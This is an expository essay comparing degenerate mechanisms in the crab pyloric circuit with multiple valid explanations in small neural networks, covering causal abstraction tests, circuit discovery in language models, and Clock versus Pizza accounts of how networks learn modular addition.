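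## Crab stomach rhythms and small networks: many mechanisms, one behaviour

Disabling parts can rule out candidate mechanisms, but it rarely shows how many are left. Researchers have counted them in two kinds of system. One is a small group of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, and researchers can simulate these neurons with millions of different settings. The other is artificial neural networks so small that a computer can search almost exhaustively for explanations of a given type.

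### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The pyloric rhythm, which moves the rear part of the stomach, has three phases. A pacemaker group of neurons fires a burst of impulses, then a neuron called LP fires, then a group called PY. The chemical synapses between them are all inhibitory, so the pacemaker silences LP and PY while it fires. Both rebound when the inhibition ends, LP normally sooner than PY.

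Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated this circuit to find out how precisely an animal has to set its properties. They used one model neuron for the pacemaker, one for LP and one for PY, with seven synapses between them. There were five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. Each of the three synapses onto PY could have any of six strengths, and each of the other four any of five. The weakest setting was no connection at all, and the strongest could hold the receiving neuron at a nearly fixed voltage. The number of combinations is

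$$\underbrace{5\times 5\times 6}_{\text{neurons}}\times\underbrace{5^4\times 6^3}_{\text{synapses}} = 150\times 135{,}000 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

They simulated all of them and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The three neurons burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| In addition, 15 measures of timing fall within the lobsters' normal range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

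The behaviour alone, which is evidence from above, therefore excluded almost 98 per cent of the candidates. The remaining candidates still included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses covered the full range of strengths. The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, although strengths up to 100 nanosiemens were tested. This synapse is also weak in real animals. PY usually starts firing slightly before LP stops, and strong inhibition from LP would probably prevent that.

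Prinz and colleagues then made the requirement much stricter. They chose a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm, and looked for circuits within 10 per cent of each on all 15 measures. They still found 534, 633 and 207 circuits respectively, and the strengths of most synapses still covered the whole range. However, the fast, medium and slow circuits had different versions of the pacemaker. The speed of the rhythm is therefore good evidence about the pacemaker but weak evidence about most of the synapses.

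These may not be 452,516 different mechanisms. In nearly all of them, a pacemaker inhibits two other neurons, which then rebound, so we could equally call them one mechanism with many possible settings. The better description depends on the behaviour we want to explain. Inhibition and rebound explain the order of the bursts, but we need the settings to predict what happens when a drug blocks one type of channel.

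Whether real animals differ this much is a separate question, and in *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of simulations is an adequate way to answer it. The exact count depends on which settings the researchers chose to simulate. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a more recent paper using a different kind of model, still found wide variation. Seven of 15 parameters covered more than 94 per cent of their allowed range, even among circuits with similar timing. Measurements in animals are better evidence. In *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, Marder (2023) reports that a given property of the same identified neuron varies two- to sixfold from one animal to another, which is a lot, but much less than in the simulated synapses.

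### Why an average neuron can fail

A common way to build a model neuron is to measure each type of channel in several animals and use the averages. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, showed how this can go wrong. They gave 2,000 model neurons random maximal conductances, which determine how much current each type of channel can carry. They picked the 164 that fired exactly one spike in each burst and built a new model neuron from their average conductances, but it fired three spikes per burst.

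| Model neuron | Sodium conductance (mS/cm²) | Potassium conductance (mS/cm²) | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough potassium current to reset its voltage after the first and enough sodium current to produce the second. If either conductance is low, the neuron fires only once. On a graph of one conductance against the other, the single-spike neurons therefore form an L along the two axes. Their average lies outside the L, where both conductances are large enough for more spikes. Of 500 neurons with conductances within one standard deviation of the average, only 28 per cent fired a single spike.

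The averages are accurate findings about the parts, but they leave out how the parts vary together. If a laboratory measured sodium channels in some animals and potassium channels in others, it would find that both conductances tend to be low. To discover that only one needs to be low, it would have to measure both in the same cell. Averaging doesn't always fail, though. When Golowasch and colleagues averaged the neurons that fired two spikes, the averaged neuron also fired two, and the same held for higher spike counts.

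### Heating circuits that look alike

Circuits with the same rhythm can respond differently when an experimenter disturbs them. Temperature is a useful disturbance because it affects every channel, but not equally. Biologists describe the effect with a number called $Q_{10}$, the factor by which a process increases when the temperature rises by 10 °C. Relative to a reference temperature $T_{\text{ref}}$, the factor at temperature $T$ is

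$$R(T) = Q_{10}^{(T-T_{\text{ref}})/10}$$

If two conductances have $Q_{10}$ values of 1.2 and 2, warming by 15 °C multiplies them by about 1.3 and 2.8. If they balance at the lower temperature, they will no longer balance at the higher one unless something compensates.

Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, built 36 models that maintained the pyloric rhythm from 10 to 25 °C. The rhythm sped up with warming, but each neuron's burst took up about the same share of the cycle. The currents that produced the rhythm changed much more. In one pacemaker neuron, the A-type potassium current helped end the burst at 10 °C, but at 25 °C a calcium-dependent potassium current had largely replaced it.

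Removing the same current can therefore have different effects at different temperatures. In one model, removing the A current at 10 °C destroyed the rhythm, but removing it at 25 °C left the rhythm almost normal. In another, removing the calcium-dependent current slowed the rhythm at 10 °C but silenced the whole circuit at 25 °C. An experimenter working at only one temperature could easily misjudge how important either current is.

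Real circuits also respond differently to heat. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, used a drug to isolate the pacemakers of 14 crabs, then warmed the pacemakers from 11 to 31 °C. Seven stopped, three sped up throughout, and four levelled off or slowed down. Yet all the animals look normal at 11 °C, the usual temperature in Marder's laboratory.

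The surviving candidates all predict a normal rhythm at 11 °C but differ in what they predict at 31 °C, so the response at 31 °C can help to choose between them. It is still hard to infer the conductances from the way a circuit fails, because the response also depends on how sensitive the circuit's components are to temperature. Alonso and Marder had to choose 24 temperature sensitivities for each model as well as 31 conductances, and they always found several sets of sensitivities that worked with the same conductances. An animal's history also affects the response. Marder reports that circuits recorded in 2012 and 2021, when the sea was warmer, kept working at 31 °C, whereas those recorded in 2006 and 2016 had stopped by that temperature.

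More specific disturbances could help narrow the candidates. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that injecting current into a rhythmic circuit can shift the timing of its bursts in ways that reveal the strength of individual connections. Requiring a circuit to work in more conditions also reduces the number of candidates. Random searches rarely find models that tolerate a wide range of temperatures, and Prinz and colleagues expected their own list to shrink if the circuits also had to work in the presence of the chemicals that modify the rhythm in living animals.

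### Counting explanations of a tiny network

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network, whereas they have to estimate the conductances in a biological one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether knowing every weight is enough to single out one explanation. They trained small networks to compute logic gates such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

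They tested two strategies that researchers use on larger networks:

- **Circuit first.** Find a set of neurons and connections that gives the right answers by itself, then work out which logic gate each neuron implements.
- **Algorithm first.** Write down a formula for XOR, then look for neurons that correspond to its intermediate steps and check the match by intervening on them.

Starting with circuits, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. These averaged 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Starting with algorithms, they tried only two formulas and found 159 ways to place them in the network, with perfect matches for both.

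The number of explanations grew rapidly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

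One reason for the large numbers is that a neuron's activation can have more than two levels. In one circuit, a neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. If we count only the highest level as "on", the neuron detects that both inputs are 0, but if we count the middle level too, it detects that at least one input is 0. Both readings fit the activations but lead to different formulas for the whole circuit.

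These counts probably exaggerate how much remains unknown, judging by a second XOR network that Méloux and colleagues list in full. They tried 56 formulas on it, and only four survived, in a total of 12 placements. One of the four combines "at least one input is 1" with "the inputs are not both 1". Another uses "neither input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", and outputs 1 when neither of these holds. The two formulas use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged, so they seem to be two descriptions of one mechanism. Some real alternatives remain, but in all 12 placements the same neuron tracks whether both inputs are 1.

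When Méloux and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each gate they added, up to about four gates. They suggest this is because a network with more to compute has to use its neurons more efficiently. Stricter demands on the crab's circuit should likewise leave fewer candidates.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping activity

The algorithm-first strategy depends on the theory of causal abstraction. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network's activity, and changing that activity affects the network's output in the same way as changing the variable affects the algorithm's. The standard test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that uses the algorithm to predict the result. The researcher replaces activity on a *base* input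 with activity from a *source* input, makes the same replacement in the algorithm, and checks whether the two outputs agree.

Suppose we think a network computes XOR in three steps. It checks whether at least one input is 1 ($P$), checks whether the inputs are not both 1 ($Q$), and outputs 1 if $P$ and $Q$ are both true. The base input is (0, 0) and the source input is (1, 1).

| Run | $P$ | $Q$ | Output |
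|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base, with $P$ from the source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We run the network on (1, 1), record the activation of the neuron that we think carries $P$, and insert it into a run on (0, 0). The correct answer for both inputs is 0, but if the network uses the algorithm, the output should now be 1. An output of 1 is good evidence for the algorithm, because we would not expect it from the network's normal answers to either input.

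Now suppose the network uses a different method. One neuron computes $R$ (whether only the first input is 1), another computes $S$ (whether only the second input is 1), and the output is 1 if either is true. If we mistake the $R$ neuron for $P$, the swap replaces a 0 with a 0, so the output stays at 0, contrary to our prediction.

Researchers repeat the test for many pairs of inputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of these interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With base $b$, source $s$ and $n$ possible inputs,

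$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,s}\mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{algorithm}(b, s) = \text{network}(b, s)\,\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the outputs after the swap are equal and 0 if they are not. In the example there are four inputs and 16 pairs. The mistaken identification gives the right output for 10 of them, an accuracy of 62.5 per cent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls a match exact if the accuracy is 100 per cent and approximate if it is lower. The example suggests some caution about approximate matches, since an entirely wrong algorithm can get more than half of the cases right.

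### When any algorithm fits

In a larger network, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so swapping one neuron is not enough. The theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore lets researchers translate the activations into new coordinates, swap one of those, and translate the result back. The translation only has to be reversible, but most researchers use a linear one, such as a rotation, because they assume networks represent each property along a fixed direction in their activity.

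Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, some translation matches *any* network perfectly to *any* algorithm, which makes the test uninformative. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that some activation in the layer can produce each possible output.

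The assumptions suggest why this is possible. If each input produces its own pattern of activity, a sufficiently complicated translation can identify the input from the pattern and compute the algorithm's variables. After the swap, it can supply whichever activation makes the network give the required output. The translation then performs all the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

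Sutter and colleagues confirmed the problem in experiments on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They tested whether the models matched an algorithm for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John with the right name. With a flexible enough translation, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent. They could also match the algorithm to the smallest trained models, which cannot do the task.

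A perfect match is therefore no evidence for an algorithm if researchers would have found a match whatever the network was doing. But allowing only linear translations could lead them to reject the correct algorithm, because there is good evidence that networks represent some properties non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow.

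One of their results suggests a partial answer. As training progressed, a simpler translation was enough for a perfect match. The simplicity of a translation may therefore be informative even when its existence is not. Researchers could report the accuracy for translations of increasing complexity and compare it with the accuracy for an untrained network of the same design. This would show how much of the match is due to training, though it would not settle how complex a translation to allow.

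### Different circuits, one mechanism

Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, but researchers can extract many and compare them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for a simple copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model is given five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to continue with the target. The task is the same for rare and common words, so a difference between their circuits might suggest that the model handles them differently.

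They divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data and added a mixed set as a control. They then searched for circuits in five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The search program went through the connections between attention heads and MLPs and removed each one whose disruption barely changed the model's predictions. With three fresh samples of words for each condition, this gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

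The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rare words were larger. But this did not mean that they worked differently:

- Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one band also improved performance on the others.
- In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.
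- The researchers could swap internal activity between rare and common words with interchange interventions.
- Circuits extracted repeatedly from the *same* band also differed from one another.

Makou and colleagues conclude that the program picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections. When two routes carry the same information, it can remove either but not both, and small differences in the examples may determine which it keeps.

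A failure to find differences is only convincing if the method could have found them. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one requiring them to copy from the prompt and the other to ignore it and use a memorised answer. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different parts for each rule, and the method detected the difference. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave results similar to those for copying.

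The transfer test could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The study also compared connections between whole heads and MLPs, so it could have missed differences between features within them. Circuits that were interchangeable in these tests may behave differently under other conditions, as the crab pacemakers did when they became hot. The results are good evidence that the models copy rare and common words in the same way, but they don't show which algorithm the models use.

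How researchers test a circuit also affects their results. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of the circuit's parts, including those the search had removed. In this study, doing so raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Circuits that look complete under such a test may depend on connections missing from their published diagrams.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

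Méloux and colleagues note that researchers often write about "the circuit" for a task as if there could be only one. Expecting only one seems reasonable when two explanations contradict each other about what a part does, but less so when a network contains duplicates. In the small XOR network, two neurons both track whether at least one input is 1, so an explanation that names only one of them is incomplete. Each crab has one set of conductances, but there is no single set for the species.

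Researchers could instead add constraints to rule out more explanations. The simplest constraint is to prefer the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should dismiss an explanation because it needs one more neuron than its rival. They are probably right, because training a network to give correct answers does not in itself favour the fewest parts. New evidence is a better source of constraints. Recordings can distinguish between models that fit the same wiring diagram, as in the fly's visual system, and interventions can distinguish between rival algorithms, such as those proposed for modular addition. Méloux and colleagues also recommend testing an explanation against several independent criteria, so that it is less likely to pass because one criterion is weak.

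The remaining option is to accept several explanations as long as each is useful for prediction or control. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The candidate mechanisms for the pyloric rhythm all predict the same order of bursts under normal conditions, but they can differ in whether the rhythm survives at 31 °C, so predicting that for a particular crab requires knowing which mechanism it has.

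## How small neural networks learn modular addition

Thousands of explanations can fit even a tiny network that computes XOR, so researchers need evidence that distinguishes between specific explanations. They have looked for it most persistently in networks that learn modular addition, which is ordinary addition that starts again from 0 when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12.

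The network receives two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to $n-1$, where $n$ is the modulus, and produces a logit for each of the $n$ possible answers. Researchers train it on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. It often memorises the training pairs quickly but starts to answer the other pairs correctly only thousands of training steps later, a delay known as grokking. By then it must have a method, because memorised answers would not help with new pairs.

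### Numbers on a circle

The network first converts each number into a list of learned values, the number's embedding. After training, these embeddings often contain circles. On a circle of frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the coordinates

$$E_a = (\cos \omega a,\ \sin \omega a), \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi k}{n}$$

With a modulus of 12 and a frequency of 1, the numbers are arranged as on a clock face, with consecutive numbers 30 degrees apart. With a frequency of 5, consecutive numbers are 150 degrees apart, so the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3, 8 and so on.

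A standard theory of classification predicts that a network will spread its possible answers as far apart as it can. For a modulus of 97, that would take 96 dimensions, but networks arrange the answers in a circle, which needs only two. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, explain the difference by weight decay, a penalty on large weights that researchers usually add during training. Spreading the answers out improves the loss by a limited amount, however many answers there are, but the extra penalty for doing so grows in proportion to their number. The proof that the answers should be evenly spaced assumes that the output weights already lie in a plane, so it explains why the answers form a circle better than it explains why they lie in a plane.

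### Adding angles or averaging points

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. The network has coordinates instead of angles, so it needs the identities

$$\cos \omega(a+b) = \cos \omega a \cos \omega b - \sin \omega a \sin \omega b$$
$$\sin \omega(a+b) = \sin \omega a \cos \omega b + \cos \omega a \sin \omega b$$

Every term on the right multiplies something about $a$ by something about $b$. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

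$$Q^{\text{Clock}}_c = \cos \omega(a+b-c)$$

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

This point lies at half the angle we want, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative. The network therefore has to double the angle, which also removes the ambiguity, because two opposite directions differ by 180 degrees and doubling turns that into a full circle. Doubling doesn't require multiplying the inputs. For any angle $t$, $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and two neurons that replace negative values with zero can produce an absolute value between them. The score is

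$$Q^{\text{Pizza}}_c = \left|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

Take 3 + 5 modulo 12 on the clock face. The numbers lie at 90 and 150 degrees. The Clock adds these to get 240 degrees, the position of 8. The Pizza finds a midpoint at 120 degrees, 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge, and doubles the angle to 240. Other pairs with the same sum get the same scores from the Clock but not from the Pizza:

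| Pair | Clock score for 8 | Clock score for 7 or 9 | Pizza score for 8 | Pizza score for 7 or 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The Pizza fails completely on 1 + 7 because the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although their sum is 10 rather than 8.

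Both algorithms work better with several frequencies. On one clock face, the Clock algorithm scores the right answer only 0.13 above its neighbours, and with a modulus of 113 the gap shrinks to 0.0015. If we add a circle of frequency 5 to the clock face, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answers score 1, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually further away on another.

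### Evidence that fits both algorithms

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, discovered the Clock before anyone had proposed the Pizza. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs modulo 113 and found that it relied on five frequencies. They had several kinds of evidence:

- The weights from the MLP's 512 neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten wave patterns, a cosine and a sine for each frequency.
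- Along the matching directions, the neurons' activity followed $\cos\omega(a+b)$ and $\sin\omega(a+b)$, which explained more than 90 per cent of its variance.
- Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, but removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent.

A network that used the Clock would produce these results, but one that used the Pizza should produce much the same ones. It would also put the numbers on circles, and its MLP would output the cosine and sine of the sum, scaled by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The ablations are therefore strong evidence that the network uses these five frequencies, but weak evidence about whether it multiplies or averages.

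The Clock's formula, which contains no factor that depends on $a-b$, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. This result also seems to favour the Clock, but later work on networks that cannot multiply in the attention step made it much less informative.

### What attention permits and what it excludes

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) changed the attention step to see whether the algorithm would change too. An ordinary attention head multiplies input-dependent weights by other information about the inputs, so it can form the products that the Clock needs. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with *uniform* attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight and so can only add the two embeddings. Because this operation is linear, it rules out any algorithm that multiplies the inputs at that step.

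Networks with uniform attention still learned addition modulo 59 perfectly. Two measures suggested that they did so differently:

| Measure | Uniform attention | Learnable attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry: how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance: how little the right answer's logit depends on $a-b$, from 0 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

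Gradient symmetry should be high if only the average of the embeddings matters, and distance irrelevance should be low if the midpoint's distance from the centre scales the output. When the researchers kept only one circle of the uniform network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the network's logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

That single circle gave the right answer for only 33 per cent of pairs, but three circles together, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44, reached 91 per cent. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite each other on the frequency 17 circle, where the Pizza's scaling factor is only 0.03. The factor is 0.53 on the frequency 3 circle and 0.34 on the frequency 44 circle, so the network can still find the answer.

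Zhong and colleagues then blended uniform and learnable attention in different proportions. As the learnable share increased, the measurements changed fairly sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like, and in wider networks this change occurred at a higher share. The comparisons included only networks whose embeddings formed clean circles, about a third of the one-layer networks they trained. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves.

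Uniform attention rules out the Clock because the Clock needs multiplication. Learnable attention makes multiplication possible, but the network can still average instead. The researchers built the attention in, so its presence doesn't show that training made use of it. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) nevertheless later assumed, in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, that their network used the trigonometric identities because it had attention.

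Zhong and colleagues had better evidence than this, since they measured how each network behaved. But both of their measures cover the whole network, from embeddings to logits, and can vary for reasons other than the step where Clock and Pizza differ.

### How many neurons double an angle

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found one such reason in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, while studying how the MLP doubles the midpoint's angle. They trained 151 networks with uniform attention. In most of them, nearly every neuron had a main frequency and a preferred direction $\varphi$ on that circle. The neuron responded when the midpoint lay on the $\varphi$ side of the centre, and its output weights favoured answers near the angle $2\varphi$.

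No single neuron doubles the angle accurately, but the sum over many neurons does. If the preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle, the sum approximates an integral that has an exact value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\big[\cos(t-\varphi)\big]\cos(\omega c-2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(2t-\omega c)$$

Here $t$ is the midpoint's direction, $\omega(a+b)/2$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is the score we want, apart from the midpoint's distance from the centre. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by only 3 to 5 per cent.

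The Clock formula, however, explained 98 per cent of the variance in this network's logits and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent, although the network had uniform attention and could not have used the Clock. The Clock formula fitted better because most neurons also responded weakly at twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to $-\cos\omega(a-b)\cos\omega(a+b-c)$, which helps most when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other and the Pizza is weakest.

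With $x = \omega(a-b)/2$, the Pizza's factor $|\cos x|$ ranges from 0 to 1. If the weaker frequency subtracts $0.4\cos 2x$, the result stays between 0.4 and about 0.71, so the scores depend much less on the distance between $a$ and $b$. Zhong and colleagues had noticed circles that compensate in this way, but thought they had little influence on their network's answers.

A close fit to the Clock formula is poor evidence that a network uses the Clock algorithm, because a network that only averages can fit the formula even better than Nanda and colleagues' network, which fitted it at 95 per cent.

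### Approximate remainders

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked at what neurons receive *before* they replace negative values with zero. In the first layer of both transformers and plain MLPs, this input was close to a sum of two waves:

$$N(a,b) = \cos(\omega a+\varphi_a) + \cos(\omega b+\varphi_b)$$

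It contained no product of $a$ and $b$. Nanda and colleagues had described most neurons with products of sines and cosines, but they had measured activity after negative values were replaced with zero. That replacement can itself create such products from a sum, so the two descriptions are compatible. Nanda and colleagues also found products in the output of two attention heads, which suggests that attention did some multiplication.

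McCracken and colleagues proposed that all these networks follow one general scheme based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows when a few remainders are enough to identify a number. For example, if the answer to a sum modulo 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The possible answers divisible by 4 are 0, 4 and 8, so if the answer is also divisible by 4, it must be 8. Each of these lists is a coset, a set of numbers that share a remainder. A neuron with a frequency of 4 cannot distinguish the numbers on the first list, because its wave repeats every three steps.

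A prime modulus such as 113 has no useful cosets. But the numbers that make a neuron respond still lie close together on the circle for that neuron's frequency, and McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency raises the scores of a different set of answers, and only the right answer is in every set.

This account also predicts roughly how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks $m$ frequencies at random and adds up their cosine scores. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ if

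$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

Six frequencies are enough for a 90 per cent chance of a lead greater than $0.1m$ when the modulus $n$ is 113, and 13 are enough when it is a million. The number required grows with the logarithm of $n$, as did the number of frequencies in trained networks. The one clear exception is MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which use all of the roughly $n/2$ available frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

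Any method that adds up cosine scores benefits from more frequencies, so the formula alone is not evidence for the remainder account. Networks trained with a modulus of 66, which does have exact cosets, provide better evidence because they tended to use the frequencies that correspond to those cosets. This still leaves open the original question of whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza, since McCracken and colleagues treat both as ways of carrying out the same scheme.

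### Looking at neurons in groups

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, tackled that question by putting all neurons with the same frequency into one group. If each neuron treats $a$ and $b$ alike, so that $\varphi_a = \varphi_b = \varphi$, its input becomes

$$(\cos\omega a+\cos\omega b)\cos\varphi - (\sin\omega a+\sin\omega b)\sin\varphi$$

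The two sums in brackets are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Every neuron in the group therefore receives some mixture of these two numbers. If we plot all pairs with these numbers as coordinates, the points fill a disc, and pairs with the same sum spread out along a line through its centre. The Clock would instead produce a ring, where all pairs with the same sum fall on one point. If the two phases are unrelated, a group needs four coordinates, and the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

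The researchers downloaded a supposed Pizza network and a supposed Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in a group's input. A ring also has only two dimensions, so this figure alone would not exclude the Clock, but both networks had the same disc, which counts against it. In both, the neurons also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had regarded as characteristic of the Pizza.

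Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of numbers each neuron responded to most. Networks with uniform and learnable attention gave very similar results. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, differed clearly from these and formed a torus.

Grouping the neurons changed the conclusion because it isolated the step where the two algorithms differ. The logits combine several frequencies and everything the neurons do to their inputs, and Yip and colleagues had already shown that this can make averaging look like the Clock. A single neuron responds to only one direction, so it cannot show whether the pairs form a ring or a disc. Researchers therefore had to know which neurons belonged together before they could use the neurons' activity to distinguish the two algorithms.

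Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally, and that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm. Their conclusion seems slightly too strong. Gradient symmetry separates the two designs fairly well, although not in every case. With learnable attention, some first-layer neurons also receive a term that depends directly on $a+b$, which adding the embeddings could not produce. They describe attention here as a weak non-linearity. On this evidence, these networks are very unlikely to work mainly by the Clock, but they may well both average the embeddings and do a little multiplication.

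### Whether different networks learn the same thing

The dispute matters beyond modular addition because of the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Two unrelated algorithms for the same simple task would have been a strong counterexample. If the hypothesis is true, explaining a small network can help explain a larger one. Researchers have since looked for the Clock in large language models.

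The hypothesis is more plausible for algorithms than for the neurons that carry them out. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on addition modulo 31 with different learning rules, which turn errors into weight changes. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same kind of wave-based computation. But judging by the size of the neurons' outgoing weights, the first layer effectively used about 154 of its 256 neurons under a standard rule, and about 254 under a rule that gave every neuron a training signal of equal size. Networks that spread the computation across more neurons were also more robust to random deletion of neurons, so the damage from an ablation depends partly on how a network was trained, even if the algorithm is the same.

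Sager and colleagues found no sign of the Pizza algorithm. This doesn't conflict with the finding of discs, because their networks receive the two numbers side by side, and that arrangement led to a torus in the earlier study.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested the hypothesis on other groups. A mathematical group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the turns of a clock hand or the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. They proposed that a network represents the two input operations as matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. For turns of a clock hand, this amounts to the Clock. In a network trained on the rearrangements, two sets of matrices explained 85 per cent of the variance in the logits. Networks that started from different random weights learned different sets. Chughtai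 and colleagues therefore accepted only a weak form of universality, in which networks share general principles but not particular circuits.

McCracken and colleagues report that Dashiell Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and concluded instead that the networks relied on cosets, such as all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place. McCracken and colleagues see this as a refutation of the matrix account. They conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will turn up for every group, but they have not tested the many groups between modular addition and rearrangements. The fit to the logits cannot settle this dispute, just as it could not settle the one over the Clock, because the logits are the network's output and more than one internal computation might produce them.

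### Multiplication as addition

Modular multiplication at first looked like an exception to the pattern, because Furuta and colleagues had found that networks trained on it seemed to use every frequency, not just a few. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that the method appeared complicated only because researchers had listed the numbers in their usual order.

Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3, starting with $3^0$, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. They include every number from 1 to 6, so we can replace each number with its exponent. To multiply 2 by 4, we add their exponents, 2 and 4, to get 6. The powers repeat every six steps, so $3^6$ equals $3^0$, which is 1. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Like the calculator's logarithm method, this replaces multiplication with addition, but here the multiplication is modulo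 7 and the addition is modulo 6.

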